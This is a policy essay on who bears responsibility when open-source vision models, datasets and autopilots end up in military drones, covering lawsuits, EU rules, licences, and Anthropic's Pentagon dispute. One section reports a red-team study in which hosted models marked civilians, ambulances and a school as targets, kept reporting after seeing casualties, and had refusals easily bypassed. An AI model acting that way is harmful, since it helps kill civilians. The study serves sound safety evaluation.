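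In *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, Curriden (2026) reported on 18 May that the four companies had asked a federal judge in Dallas to dismiss the cases. The judge had not ruled at the last report. In a reply quoted by RBC-Ukraine, the plaintiffs reject the charge that their theory is unprecedented, saying that courts routinely make people pay for foreseeable harm, whether from a dog bite or from opioids sold in disregard of warning signs. They also say that they sued in time because they only learned where the chips came from in September 2024, after the companies had allegedly made false statements.

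The opioid comparison helps victims only if they have evidence that a chip maker saw similarly odd orders from a particular distributor. Drug distributors could see a small-town pharmacy ordering far more pills than its customers could take, just as the morphine wholesaler could see how much the country doctor was buying. Chips that keep turning up in wreckage show that some distributor is leaking them, but not which one.

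Even victims who win might receive little money. If Texas law governs, the jury divides responsibility among everyone who contributed, including those the court can't reach, and a defendant generally pays only its own share unless that share is more than half. Suppose a family's loss is worth $10 million and the jury assigns 95% of the responsibility to the Russian military and 5% to a chip maker. The chip maker would owe $500,000, and the family would have to seek the rest from Russia. Lepora and Goodin denied that moral responsibility divides this way, but a jury must divide responsibility to award damages under this rule.

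### What the new European rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for people hurt by faulty software to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and another person's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what either of them owes the victim.

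The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the defects instead of the volunteer who wrote it. The company is also the one that tests the combination and earns money from it. The two students who made *AegisBench* would almost certainly be exempt if they gave their detectors away. A company such as Ultralytics is harder to classify, because it publishes its detectors openly and also sells licences to businesses. A court would have to decide whether the free release is part of the business. The directive's preamble treats software as commercial if it is supplied for a price or in exchange for personal data that is used commercially.

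A larger problem for weapons victims would be proving a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a tracker that follows a person accurately is working as intended, even if the use is terrible. Victims would have a better argument if the drone mistook a civilian car for a military one. But the fault may then lie in how the weapon's builder trained or combined the parts, and the directive gives a component maker a defence when the fault lies in the design of the finished product. A Ukrainian victim might not be able to use the directive, since a Russian drone was never on the European market and a European court may well apply Ukrainian law to an injury in Ukraine.

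The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for AI systems, but it exempts those marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm built them. According to its preamble, national security remains a matter for the member states, and international law is the better framework for AI in military operations. The Act can apply to the civilian use of a general tracker sold to shops, because the tracker isn't exclusively military, but it imposes few duties on most free and open-source systems. If an arms maker builds the tracker into a weapon, the Act doesn't apply to the weapon.

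That exclusion also weakens claims for damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the AI Act doesn't apply to weapons, victims can't use it to establish this presumption for the AI in a drone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

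### What the victim of a tracker would have to prove

Suppose investigators recover an unencrypted model file from a drone that has killed a civilian in Ukraine, and its weights closely match those of a detector that an American company gave away online. The victim's family sues the company for negligence in its home state. They would have to prove several things:

1. **Origin.** The drone was running a model derived from this company's release when it killed the victim.
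2. **Duty.** The company owed some care to strangers in another country whom its users might hurt.
3. **Breach.** A reasonable developer would have done something differently, such as holding back the weights or leaving out a class of object.
4. **Causation.** The precaution would probably have prevented the death, or at least the model was a substantial factor in it.
5. **Responsibility despite the attacker.** The Russian decision to launch the drone doesn't relieve the company of liability.

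The family could probably prove the last of these. A later crime often breaks the chain of legal causation, but usually not if the possibility of that crime is what made the conduct risky. After years of news reports about military use, the company could hardly claim to be surprised by it. Whether the family can prove where the component came from depends on luck in the forensic investigation.

Duty and causation are much harder to prove. In *Hamilton* the judges feared that manufacturers would be liable to an unlimited number of people because of sellers they couldn't control, and a company that publishes a file has even less control and even more possible victims. On causation, the company would point to several similar detectors that the drone's builders could have downloaded instead. This is a poor moral excuse but a good defence in a negligence case, because the family has to show that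 the company's carelessness made a difference. The company would be much more exposed to liability if nobody else had published a similar component.

The family could instead claim that the detector was a defective product, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. The detector's maker would also argue that the First Amendment protects publication, as the encryption cases suggest it does for source code.

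All of this assumes that the killing was unlawful, so a soldier's family would usually fail, because killing enemy soldiers in combat isn't normally a legal wrong. If the attacker were an American ally, a court might refuse to hear the case. In 2003 an Israeli army bulldozer killed Rachel Corrie, an American protester in Gaza. Her parents and several Palestinian families sued Caterpillar, the manufacturer. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, and judging the sale would have meant judging American foreign policy.

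A claim for aiding and abetting would need stronger evidence of the company's state of mind. A public release provides almost none, so the evidence would have to come from direct contact between the company and the weapon's builders. If a drone workshop had emailed the company footage of a strike on a market and complained that the tracking boxes drifted off moving people, and one of the company's engineers had privately sent a fix, the family could show that the company knew who the user was and what the software was for, and gave that user help nobody else got.

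## Do licences, codes of conduct and withdrawals keep components out of weapons?

Licences, codes of conduct and withdrawals don't often keep components out of weapons. Export law and the courts mostly reach suppliers who deal with a known customer, so developers who publish their work have had to find their own ways of keeping it out of weapons. They have written codes of conduct, put limits into licences and withdrawn datasets, and companies that host models train them to refuse some requests. Most of these measures restrict only people who are willing to comply, and people who build weapons in drone workshops usually aren't willing.

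### ArduPilot's pledge

ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that ZIR uses in its strike drones, has had a rule against weapons since January 2018. Volunteers in many countries write the software, which steers drones, boats and other vehicles along a route. The Developer Code of Conduct of ArduPilot (2018) commits everyone who joins the development team to "Not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". Members also promise to try to understand what a project is for when they have reason to think the vehicle may become a weapon. An American exporter who sees a red flag has much the same duty.

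The code forbids the people it covers to change ArduPilot on purpose to support weapons, or to knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it. This rule applies all the time, while most of the others, such as the one on harassment, apply only when someone is taking part in the project or speaking for it. It has no exception for self-defence, so a Ukrainian team member who builds strike drones for the army at weekends breaks it.

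The project can punish a member by rejecting contributions or banning the person, but it has no such power over someone who only downloads the software. ArduPilot is licensed under the GNU General Public License (GPL), version 3, which lets anyone run and change a program for any purpose. It mainly requires people who pass on copies to include the source code and grant the same freedoms. A maintainer could not simply add a ban on weapons, because the GPL lets users remove any "further restriction". Replacing the licence would require the consent of every copyright holder, and after 18 years there are hundreds of them.

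On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used ArduPilot to attack Russia's long-range bombers at four airbases, in an operation called Spiderweb. Ukrainian agents had smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in containers on lorries. *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* (Rudra) reports that the operators used ArduPilot to set flight paths and manage navigation. Ukrainian reports said 41 aircraft were damaged. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives a lower American estimate of about 20 aircraft hit, 10 of them wrecked.

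Two of the project's founders reacted with astonishment, in comments that expressed neither approval nor regret. Chris Anderson called it "crazy" that software he had helped create 18 years earlier was destroying much of the Russian air force. Jason Short wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome", and added that he had just wanted to make flying robots.

Nobody has shown that a member of the ArduPilot team helped with the attack, so the team may have kept its pledge even though its software flew the drones. In a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer writing on the team's behalf acknowledges that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in many conflicts, and says the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise such projects. Another participant, who is selective about whom to help, has always "cringed a bit" at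 a feature for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because the calculation is the same as for dropping a bomb.

When developers refuse to help a weapon builder, the builder loses the advice of the people who know the software best. That loss is probably small, because the manuals and years of forum answers are public. The pledge may also keep targeting features out of the official version, and ZIR did have to supply its own target-finding software. But ZIR would probably have wanted its own anyway, since that software is much of what it sells.

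Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told Hamill that restricting open source because of the attack would be like banning knives after a stabbing. She said open-source licensing involves no judgement about users, and "we leave that to the law makers and regulators". US regulators, however, have mostly exempted published software from export control, so neither ArduPilot's licence nor the US export regulations contain a general rule against using it in weapons.

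### What the licences allow

Brock is describing a principle in the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to decide which licences count as open source. A licence fails the definition if it stops anyone from using a program in a specific "field of endeavor". The practical reason is that programmers build software from hundreds of other people's parts. If each author banned different uses, someone combining 50 parts would have to obey 50 lists, some of them contradictory. Another worry is that if authors can exclude armies, they can also exclude abortion clinics or gun shops.

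In 2006, developers of GPU, a project for sharing computing power, added a clause to its GPL licence that forbade using the program to harm a human being. They later dropped the clause because it conflicted with the GPL and the Open Source Definition.

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, deliberately give up the open-source label. They allow free use of a model except for a list of banned uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same list on the next user. In principle, the bans therefore also bind integrators. But the lists differ, and the best-known one, in the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, bans uses such as exploiting children and spreading harmful falsehoods but does not mention weapons or military use.

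The licences of widely used vision models vary even within one company. Meta's DINO models, which turn a picture into numbers that other software can use to detect or match objects, appear alongside its Segment Anything models (SAM) in this comparison:

| Release | Licence | Limit on military use |
|---|---|---|
| SAM (2023), SAM 2 (2024), DINOv2 (2023) | Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence | None |
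| DINOv3 and SAM 3 (2025) | Meta's own licences | Work under American arms rules, and some or all other military use |
| Ultralytics' YOLOv5 and YOLO11 | AGPL, a stricter relative of the GPL, or a paid licence | None in the AGPL |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | A RAIL licence | None by name |

Meta has therefore become more restrictive, but its wording is ambiguous. The 2025 licences rule out activities subject to the State Department's arms regulations. They also rule out uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". This could mean all military uses, or only those that trade law already forbids. On the narrow reading, Meta could not object if a Polish arms maker used SAM 3 in a drone made without American parts or help. Anyone who finds the terms too strict can instead use SAM 2, which Meta can't take back from people who already hold it under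 the Apache licence.

Ultralytics releases YOLO11 under the AGPL, which requires a company that sells a product containing the model, or lets people use it over a network, to offer those users the source code. Companies can buy a commercial licence to avoid this. An army that trains YOLO11 and flies it in its own drones isn't distributing it to outsiders, so it doesn't have to share the code, and the AGPL restricts it less than a firm that sells software for counting shoppers.

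No publicly known lawsuit has enforced a ban on military use in a model's licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright. But a developer would first have to find the model inside a weapon, which investigators have rarely managed. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is also unsettled, and without copyright a licence binds only someone who agreed to it. If the user is the American military, or a contractor acting with its authority, federal law lets a copyright owner claim money but not a court order to stop the use.

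In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's language model, into a tool for military intelligence. Llama's terms banned military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back from people who already had it. Within days Meta announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

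A licence can still influence people who care about obeying it. A large arms company has lawyers who check every component, so it would probably avoid SAM 3 or ask Meta for permission, but a Russian volunteer workshop won't check. Such a ban may therefore restrict Ukraine's law-abiding suppliers more than the invading Russian army, even if the developer wanted to reduce unlawful killing. The ban does make the developer's intentions clear, which could matter if anyone later accused the developer of sharing a weapon builder's purpose.

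### Redmon's departure and Duke's deleted videos

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, the family of fast detectors whose name Ultralytics later adopted, as a graduate student at the University of Washington. He released the code under a joke licence that imposed no real conditions. In 2018 he ended his paper on the third version by asking what people would do with such detectors, and noted that the military was a major funder of vision research and that the US Office of Naval Research had helped pay for his own. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped working on computer vision because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

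Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published YOLOv4 that April, and Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June, four months after Redmon's announcement. CSIS says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5. Redmon's method was public and simple enough for others to rebuild, so his departure removed one skilled person from the field but left his published work available.

Redmon's withdrawal came too late to do much to keep detectors out of drones, but it wasn't pointless. He no longer contributes, and a person can reasonably refuse to do work they think is harmful even if the work continues. His decision also made it easier for younger researchers, such as those Raman and colleagues describe, to voice their doubts.

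Duke University tried to withdraw the data itself. In March 2014 its researchers used eight cameras to film people walking across campus for 85 minutes, and in 2016 they published the video as a dataset for tracking people from camera to camera. It covered more than 2,700 people and soon became a standard test for re-identification software. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, whose MegaPixels project investigated such datasets, counted more than 90 research projects in China in 2018 alone that acknowledged using it. Several of the projects involved companies that sell surveillance equipment to the Chinese state, and one came from the National University of Defense Technology, the blacklisted institution at the centre of the Cadence case.

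Duke took the dataset offline in June 2019, after MegaPixels and the *Financial Times* had drawn attention to it. The university found that the researchers had filmed outdoors and released the data to the public, neither of which its ethics board had approved. Although Duke withdrew the dataset over privacy rather than weapons, the case is the best available test of whether anyone can recall a published component.

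The withdrawal did not stop people from using the Duke data, largely because others had made their own versions. In 2017 researchers in Australia had cut the video into 36,411 still pictures of 1,812 people, which were much easier to train on, and Duke did not control their copies. FastReID, the library behind the tracker that Yang and colleagues assembled, offered models trained on the Duke pictures when it was released in 2020, a year after the withdrawal. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cite the Duke dataset or two collections of faces. They found that researchers had used the Duke data and a Microsoft collection hundreds of times after both were withdrawn.

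A paper that uses the withdrawn data isn't a weapon, and some authors may not have known of the withdrawal, since Duke's website said little about it. Others had a professional reason to keep using the data, because a new method is hard to compare with older ones unless they are all tested on the same pictures. Withdrawal might have worked better if journals and conferences had stopped accepting results on the data, but anyone with no interest in publishing could still have kept their copy.

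### Asking hosted models for targets

A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, which Redmon and Duke could not do. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how often this happens by asking general-purpose models to find people and military targets in pictures. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

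To test the models on drone footage, the researchers simulated a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions, as attack, bomber and observation drones would see them, and asked each model to mark the targets. Every model did so at least some of the time. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of cases, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The marked targets often included civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or wounded.

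In a second test, the models reported whether people were visible in a long series of drone images. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then received a picture of the result. Most kept reporting after they had seen casualties. In a version where the models also chose where the drone should fly next, GPT-6 Astra, which had rarely marked targets when asked directly, continued through all 30 locations on the map in one run and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

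The third test used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Asked to mark targets in pictures taken before the strike, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%). Three OpenAI models never marked it when simply asked, but marked it in 28% to 41% of trials once the researchers used their method for overcoming refusals. The zero scores don't show that those models would never mark the school when simply asked, because a model that would mark it 9% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of not doing so in 32 trials.

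Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets as soon as someone asked. When models refused, the researchers easily overcame the refusals. Companies can also screen requests with a separate filter, as they do for biological weapons and hacking, but no such filter blocked the researchers.

Vals AI tested what the models were willing to do. It did not assess how accurately they found targets, whether their answers complied with the laws of war, or how they would perform in a deployed weapon or in real American military work. Most of the drone pictures were artificial, and the tests did not ask the models to decide on a strike, which they typically refuse to do. The satellite result is hard to interpret, because a model may mark a school either because it is willing to help with targeting or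 because it does not recognise a school from above. Better image recognition would fix only the second problem.

Mountain rescuers also need to find people in aerial photographs. The second test asked whether anyone was visible below, which is the question SARUAV answers for search teams, and a model that refused it would be useless to them. But in the test, an explosion followed each discovery, and the pictures of casualties made the purpose clear. A supplier that watches for patterns could have stopped at that point without refusing any rescuers. The second test therefore shows a worse failure than the first, in which a refusal might sometimes be overcautious.

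Vals AI and GovAI agree that general-purpose models are still too slow and too large to guide a drone in flight. Vals AI worries more that someone could have a hosted model label large amounts of battlefield footage, then use the result to train a detector small enough to fit in a drone. The Avengers needed years of human work to build such a collection. If a model can do the labelling, labelled data will no longer be the hardest ingredient to replace, and the company hosting the model will have supplied it.

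According to EconoTimes, Anthropic responded to the findings by saying that its rules already prohibit such uses and that more safeguards were on the way, and OpenAI said it was working on training updates that cover drones and their software. Stronger refusals would push some users towards open-weight models, which run without the supplier's filters. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks and found that they were behind the leading models but often still capable enough to cause concern. A safeguard in a hosted model can therefore keep a weapon builder from using the best tool for labelling footage, but some adequate tools would remain available.

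### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American government is over two restrictions in a contract. The company supplied Claude to the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

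Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a legal label for products an adversary might sabotage. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using them, and the government banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

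The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* presents Anthropic's argument as one about safety, since the company says Claude isn't ready for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. The department replies that it, not a private company, must decide what its tools can safely do. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the government in the case, adds that voters can hold officials accountable for a war but have no such power over a company. It argues that a supplier that has become part of military systems should not keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

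That is a strong argument against letting a company switch off software mid-operation, but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides can read before they sign, because the department can buy from someone else. The government's case therefore depended partly on the fear of a sudden cut-off. An under secretary, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an occasion when one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it has no remote "kill switch".

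Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her ruling of 27 August permanently blocked the wider campaign against the company. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

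On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that there might be no kill switch, but pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

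A supplier that hosts its model can still change it to correct misuse, which is why it seems fair to expect more of it than of someone who posts weights online. The majority treated that continuing control as the source of the risk. A company that gave the Pentagon a file with no conditions could not later refuse a use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

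On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also step in. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill in July contained language that would bar the government from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining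 contract terms.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was moving its classified work from Claude to other suppliers' models, some of them adapted for military use. Anthropic told the court that the label could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A student who publishes a tracker doesn't risk losing a contract, but also doesn't have one that could limit how the tracker is used.

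Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the dispute suggests. They ruled out weapons that act without a human decision, but not software that helps people choose targets, and the American military has reportedly used Claude for that purpose in the war with Iran. Building a model into a system that directly supports target selection is also weaponization. Anthropic was willing to allow much of this, but the Pentagon still removed its models because of the uses Anthropic prohibited.

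## Which duties could bind developers and publishers, and what would they cost?

Anthropic could set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude because the two had a contract. Most people who release a detector or a dataset have no contract with its users, so the duties that researchers and institutions have proposed for them mostly apply before a release, or fall on whoever passes the files on. Universities and conferences already have schemes for some of these duties, while others are only proposals.

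### Tests, watermarks and reports

Trusilo and Danks propose that developers test a system before release, watermark it and watch for its use in conflict. In the test, a panel of novices, such as college students, and a panel of experts, such as experienced military commanders, use the system for a conflict-related task. If the novices perform nearly as well as the experts, the system may give people a military skill they lacked, and the developer should make that use harder before releasing it.

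The test suits a chatbot better than a detector, because a detector doesn't give advice. For a detector, a developer could ask two small teams of engineers to build a mock target finder, one with the new release and the other with the best detector already public. If the first team takes 20 working days and the second takes 22, the release saves a weapon builder two days, which is little reason to withhold it. If the second team needs 60 days, the release saves 40, and the developer would have to consider seriously whether to withhold it.

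The cheaper version of this experiment costs about $100,000, with three engineers on each team at $800 a day. Meta could easily afford that, but the students who made *AegisBench* could not. A public laboratory could test each year's new detectors together, though publishing the results would also help drone workshops choose a detector.

The watermark would be a hidden pattern in a model's weights. Trusilo and Danks expect fine-tuning to change weights in predictable ways, so a pattern in the weights' relative sizes should survive it. They knew of no such watermark, but Yusuke Uchida and colleagues had published one for image-recognition networks in 2017, and it survived fine-tuning. Other researchers later showed how to detect and overwrite it.

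A watermark adds little to a detector that anyone can download, because investigators can compare a recovered file with the published weights. It would add more if each downloader received a slightly different pattern, since investigators could then trace the file on a crashed drone to the account that downloaded it. Trusilo and Danks also want hidden marks in a model's output, which could help trace fake videos. Such marks would be of little use for a detector, because its output is box coordinates that the drone uses at once and nobody else sees.

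Last, Trusilo and Danks propose that companies monitor their systems for conflict use and report it to a government-run clearinghouse, which would pool information about threats. They dismiss the privacy objection, arguing that nearly all companies already make money from user data. That doesn't answer the objection, because a user who puts up with advertising hasn't agreed to let a company report them to the state. They also admit they are less confident about the politics of their proposals than about the engineering.

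### Clearer export triggers

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI proposes that governments specify which end uses of AI should trigger export controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests that they issue guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, and add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to control lists.

A trigger for autonomous weapons could close a large gap in the catch-all clauses, which mostly don't cover sales to allied armies. If the trigger applied worldwide, the Oregon firm would need a licence to sell its people-tracking program to a Polish company that it knew made autonomous attack drones. The trigger would not affect a Russian workshop that downloads a published tracker.

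New list entries are harder to write. An entry for facial recognition would miss re-identification software that matches people by their clothes and build. An entry that set a performance threshold, such as finding 80% of the people in a standard set of aerial photographs, would catch rescue software as well as military software. The threshold would also be a poor measure of usefulness in the field, since one detector that passed it on the HERIDAL dataset produced no useful lead in a real search.

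### Review before funding or publication

In Germany, researchers review one another's work for possible misuse. After the dispute over the bird flu papers, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government, called for a law and a national commission on dangerous research. The country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, preferred self-regulation. In 2014 they asked universities and institutes to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research, and many did. A researcher in any field can take a project to the local committee, which assesses whether others could directly misuse the work to cause serious harm.

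The German committees can discuss tracking models as well as viruses, whereas the American oversight of biology doesn't extend to tracking models. But the committees usually only advise, and they depend on researchers to bring them cases. The word "directly" in their criteria would also exempt most general components, as it does in the American definition of dual-use research.

American university ethics boards ordinarily don't discuss weapons. They protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. A group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap. Applicants to certain grant programmes describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the university withholds the money until the exchange is complete.

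When the organisers surveyed researchers after the first year, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often. The survey was small, so the true figure for design influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and it recorded researchers' opinions, not whether the process reduced harm. Influencing designs is still valuable, because a plan is much easier to change than a published dataset.

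NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, reviews papers after the research is done. Its code of ethics excludes research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Its checklist for authors includes a question about safeguards for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. In 2020, the first year of its ethics review, the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

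The code would exclude a paper on a deadlier guidance system and admit nearly every paper on detection. It is less clear how the organisers would treat a comparison of detectors on military vehicles, like the one from Kyiv, because its authors could say they were studying recognition, not lethality. Many researchers also post their papers and model weights online before a conference has read them. A rejection then denies them a line on their CVs, which matters to academics, but the files stay online.

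Thorough ethics review would take a lot of work. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received about 13,000 papers in 2025. Spending two hours on each would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 people working full time for a year. Conferences therefore rely on ordinary reviewers to flag worrying papers, and most of those reviewers know little about weapons.

### Checks by hosting sites

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lets publishers require a form before a download and approve requests by hand or automatically. Meta uses a form for SAM 3. Approval by hand suits a file that few people want, but at one minute per request, a million requests would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Automatic approval takes almost no work, but it only produces a list of names that nobody has checked.

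A site that hosts models could verify the identities of people who download them, as sellers of synthetic DNA are starting to do for customers with American grants. But a DNA seller manufactures each order, so a customer it refuses has to find another manufacturer, whereas someone refused a model file only needs a copy from a person the site accepted. After Meta required people to fill in a form before downloading its Llama models, other people posted copies on the same site that anyone could download without the form.

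### The case against new duties

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal, argues for leaving releases alone. He says each participant should answer for the decisions it controls. A model's developer controls training, testing and the choice to release. A hosting site controls what it displays about a file's origin and whether it scans the file. A company that builds a product controls what the finished system can do. A user who deliberately misuses the product should answer for that misuse.

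Buytaert once wanted something like a drug regulator for software, but dropped the idea because regulators approve drugs for particular uses and a general model has too many. He now prefers rules like those for road traffic. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences, so each rule falls on someone who can act on it. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty harm much easier than it is with what people can already get, and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger.

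A general detector fails both parts of that test. A drone strike that kills three people isn't a mass-casualty event in his sense, and a builder who can't get one detector will download another. Buytaert also allows for duties short of a ban, including a requirement that hosting sites record where a file came from. With such records, Vinaykumar and Kamasani might have learned why their copy of a dataset held almost three times as many images as the original, and investigators would have a better chance of tracing a model from a drone back to its sources.

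Buytaert's comparison with traffic works less well for weapons, because the driving test and the bar's licence depend on a state that can punish drivers and bar owners, and no outside regulator has that power over the Russian army. If the person with the most control is beyond the reach of the law, a rule that holds that person responsible gives victims no remedy. Buytaert accepts that a release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control, but he treats that as decisive only for catastrophes. Harm from detectors builds up across thousands of strikes, so no single release would meet his threshold.

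Free-speech objections to restricting publication are political as well as legal. A committee that judges how research might be used is also making political judgements, and its members may object to a paper because they dislike armies. Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes, and Bavaria banned them in 2024 because it wanted universities to work with the armed forces. A Bavarian researcher who wants to refuse military work can no longer cite a civil clause, while a researcher at a university that has one may find that colleagues disapprove of defence research. The First Amendment limits governments, so an American conference can refuse a paper on its own judgement, but a federal law that made conferences review papers for military risk would be much easier to challenge.

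The most practical objection to these duties is the burden on small laboratories. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest companies can meet would protect those companies from competition and push everyone else towards a few suppliers. Exempting small developers would remove that burden, but it would also exempt detectors trained on one graphics card, which can suit a drone better than a model from Meta. A fairer rule would base duties on what a developer is about to release, not on the developer's size, and would ordinarily require only an hour's thought and a written paragraph.

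GovAI recommends almost the opposite of a duty to keep components away from armies. It wants American AI companies to consider "trusted access" programmes, which would let vetted defence firms use the best coding tools with fewer guardrails to build models for autonomous drones. It also suggests they consider developing models for limited hardware that the military could buy. Otherwise, GovAI argues, the Pentagon may have to choose between less reliable American models and Chinese ones that could have their own vulnerabilities.

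Open-source software is in more than 96% of civil and military codebases, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. A broad duty to prevent military use would therefore affect payroll and maintenance programs well before it affected drones.

GovAI accepts that speeding up autonomous drones raises valid safety concerns and asks companies to weigh them against the risks of refusing. Its argument is strongest for someone who trusts the American military to fight lawfully. A better model might distinguish a school from a barracks, but that helps only if the people launching the strike want to know. Like the duties GovAI seems to oppose, its proposed trusted access programme would require companies to find out who their customers are.

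### Five cases

These duties differ mainly in when they apply and what the developer or publisher knows at that point. The five hypothetical cases below range from a public release, where the developer knows nothing about individual users, to a service whose operator can monitor them.

| Case | What the developer or publisher knows | When |
|---|---|---|
| A general detector's paper and weights | That someone will misuse it, but not who | Before release |
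| A dataset of people filmed from drones | What the pictures and labels would help a model to find | Before filming |
| Paid fine-tuning for an unnamed client | What the model must recognise, and that the client is hiding | Before starting work |
| An army unit's request for help with a coordination library | Who is asking, and perhaps not why | While the unit uses the software |
| A hosted service | What users upload, and how that changes | Throughout |

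**The general detector.** A university group has a new person detector, slightly faster than the last one. A funding panel would learn that misuse is likely but indirect, a conference would find no breach of its ethics code, and some people would give false names on a download form. A capability test would probably show that the release saves a weapon builder a few days. None of these duties would change the outcome, though a watermark or a good record of the detector's origins might help an investigator later.

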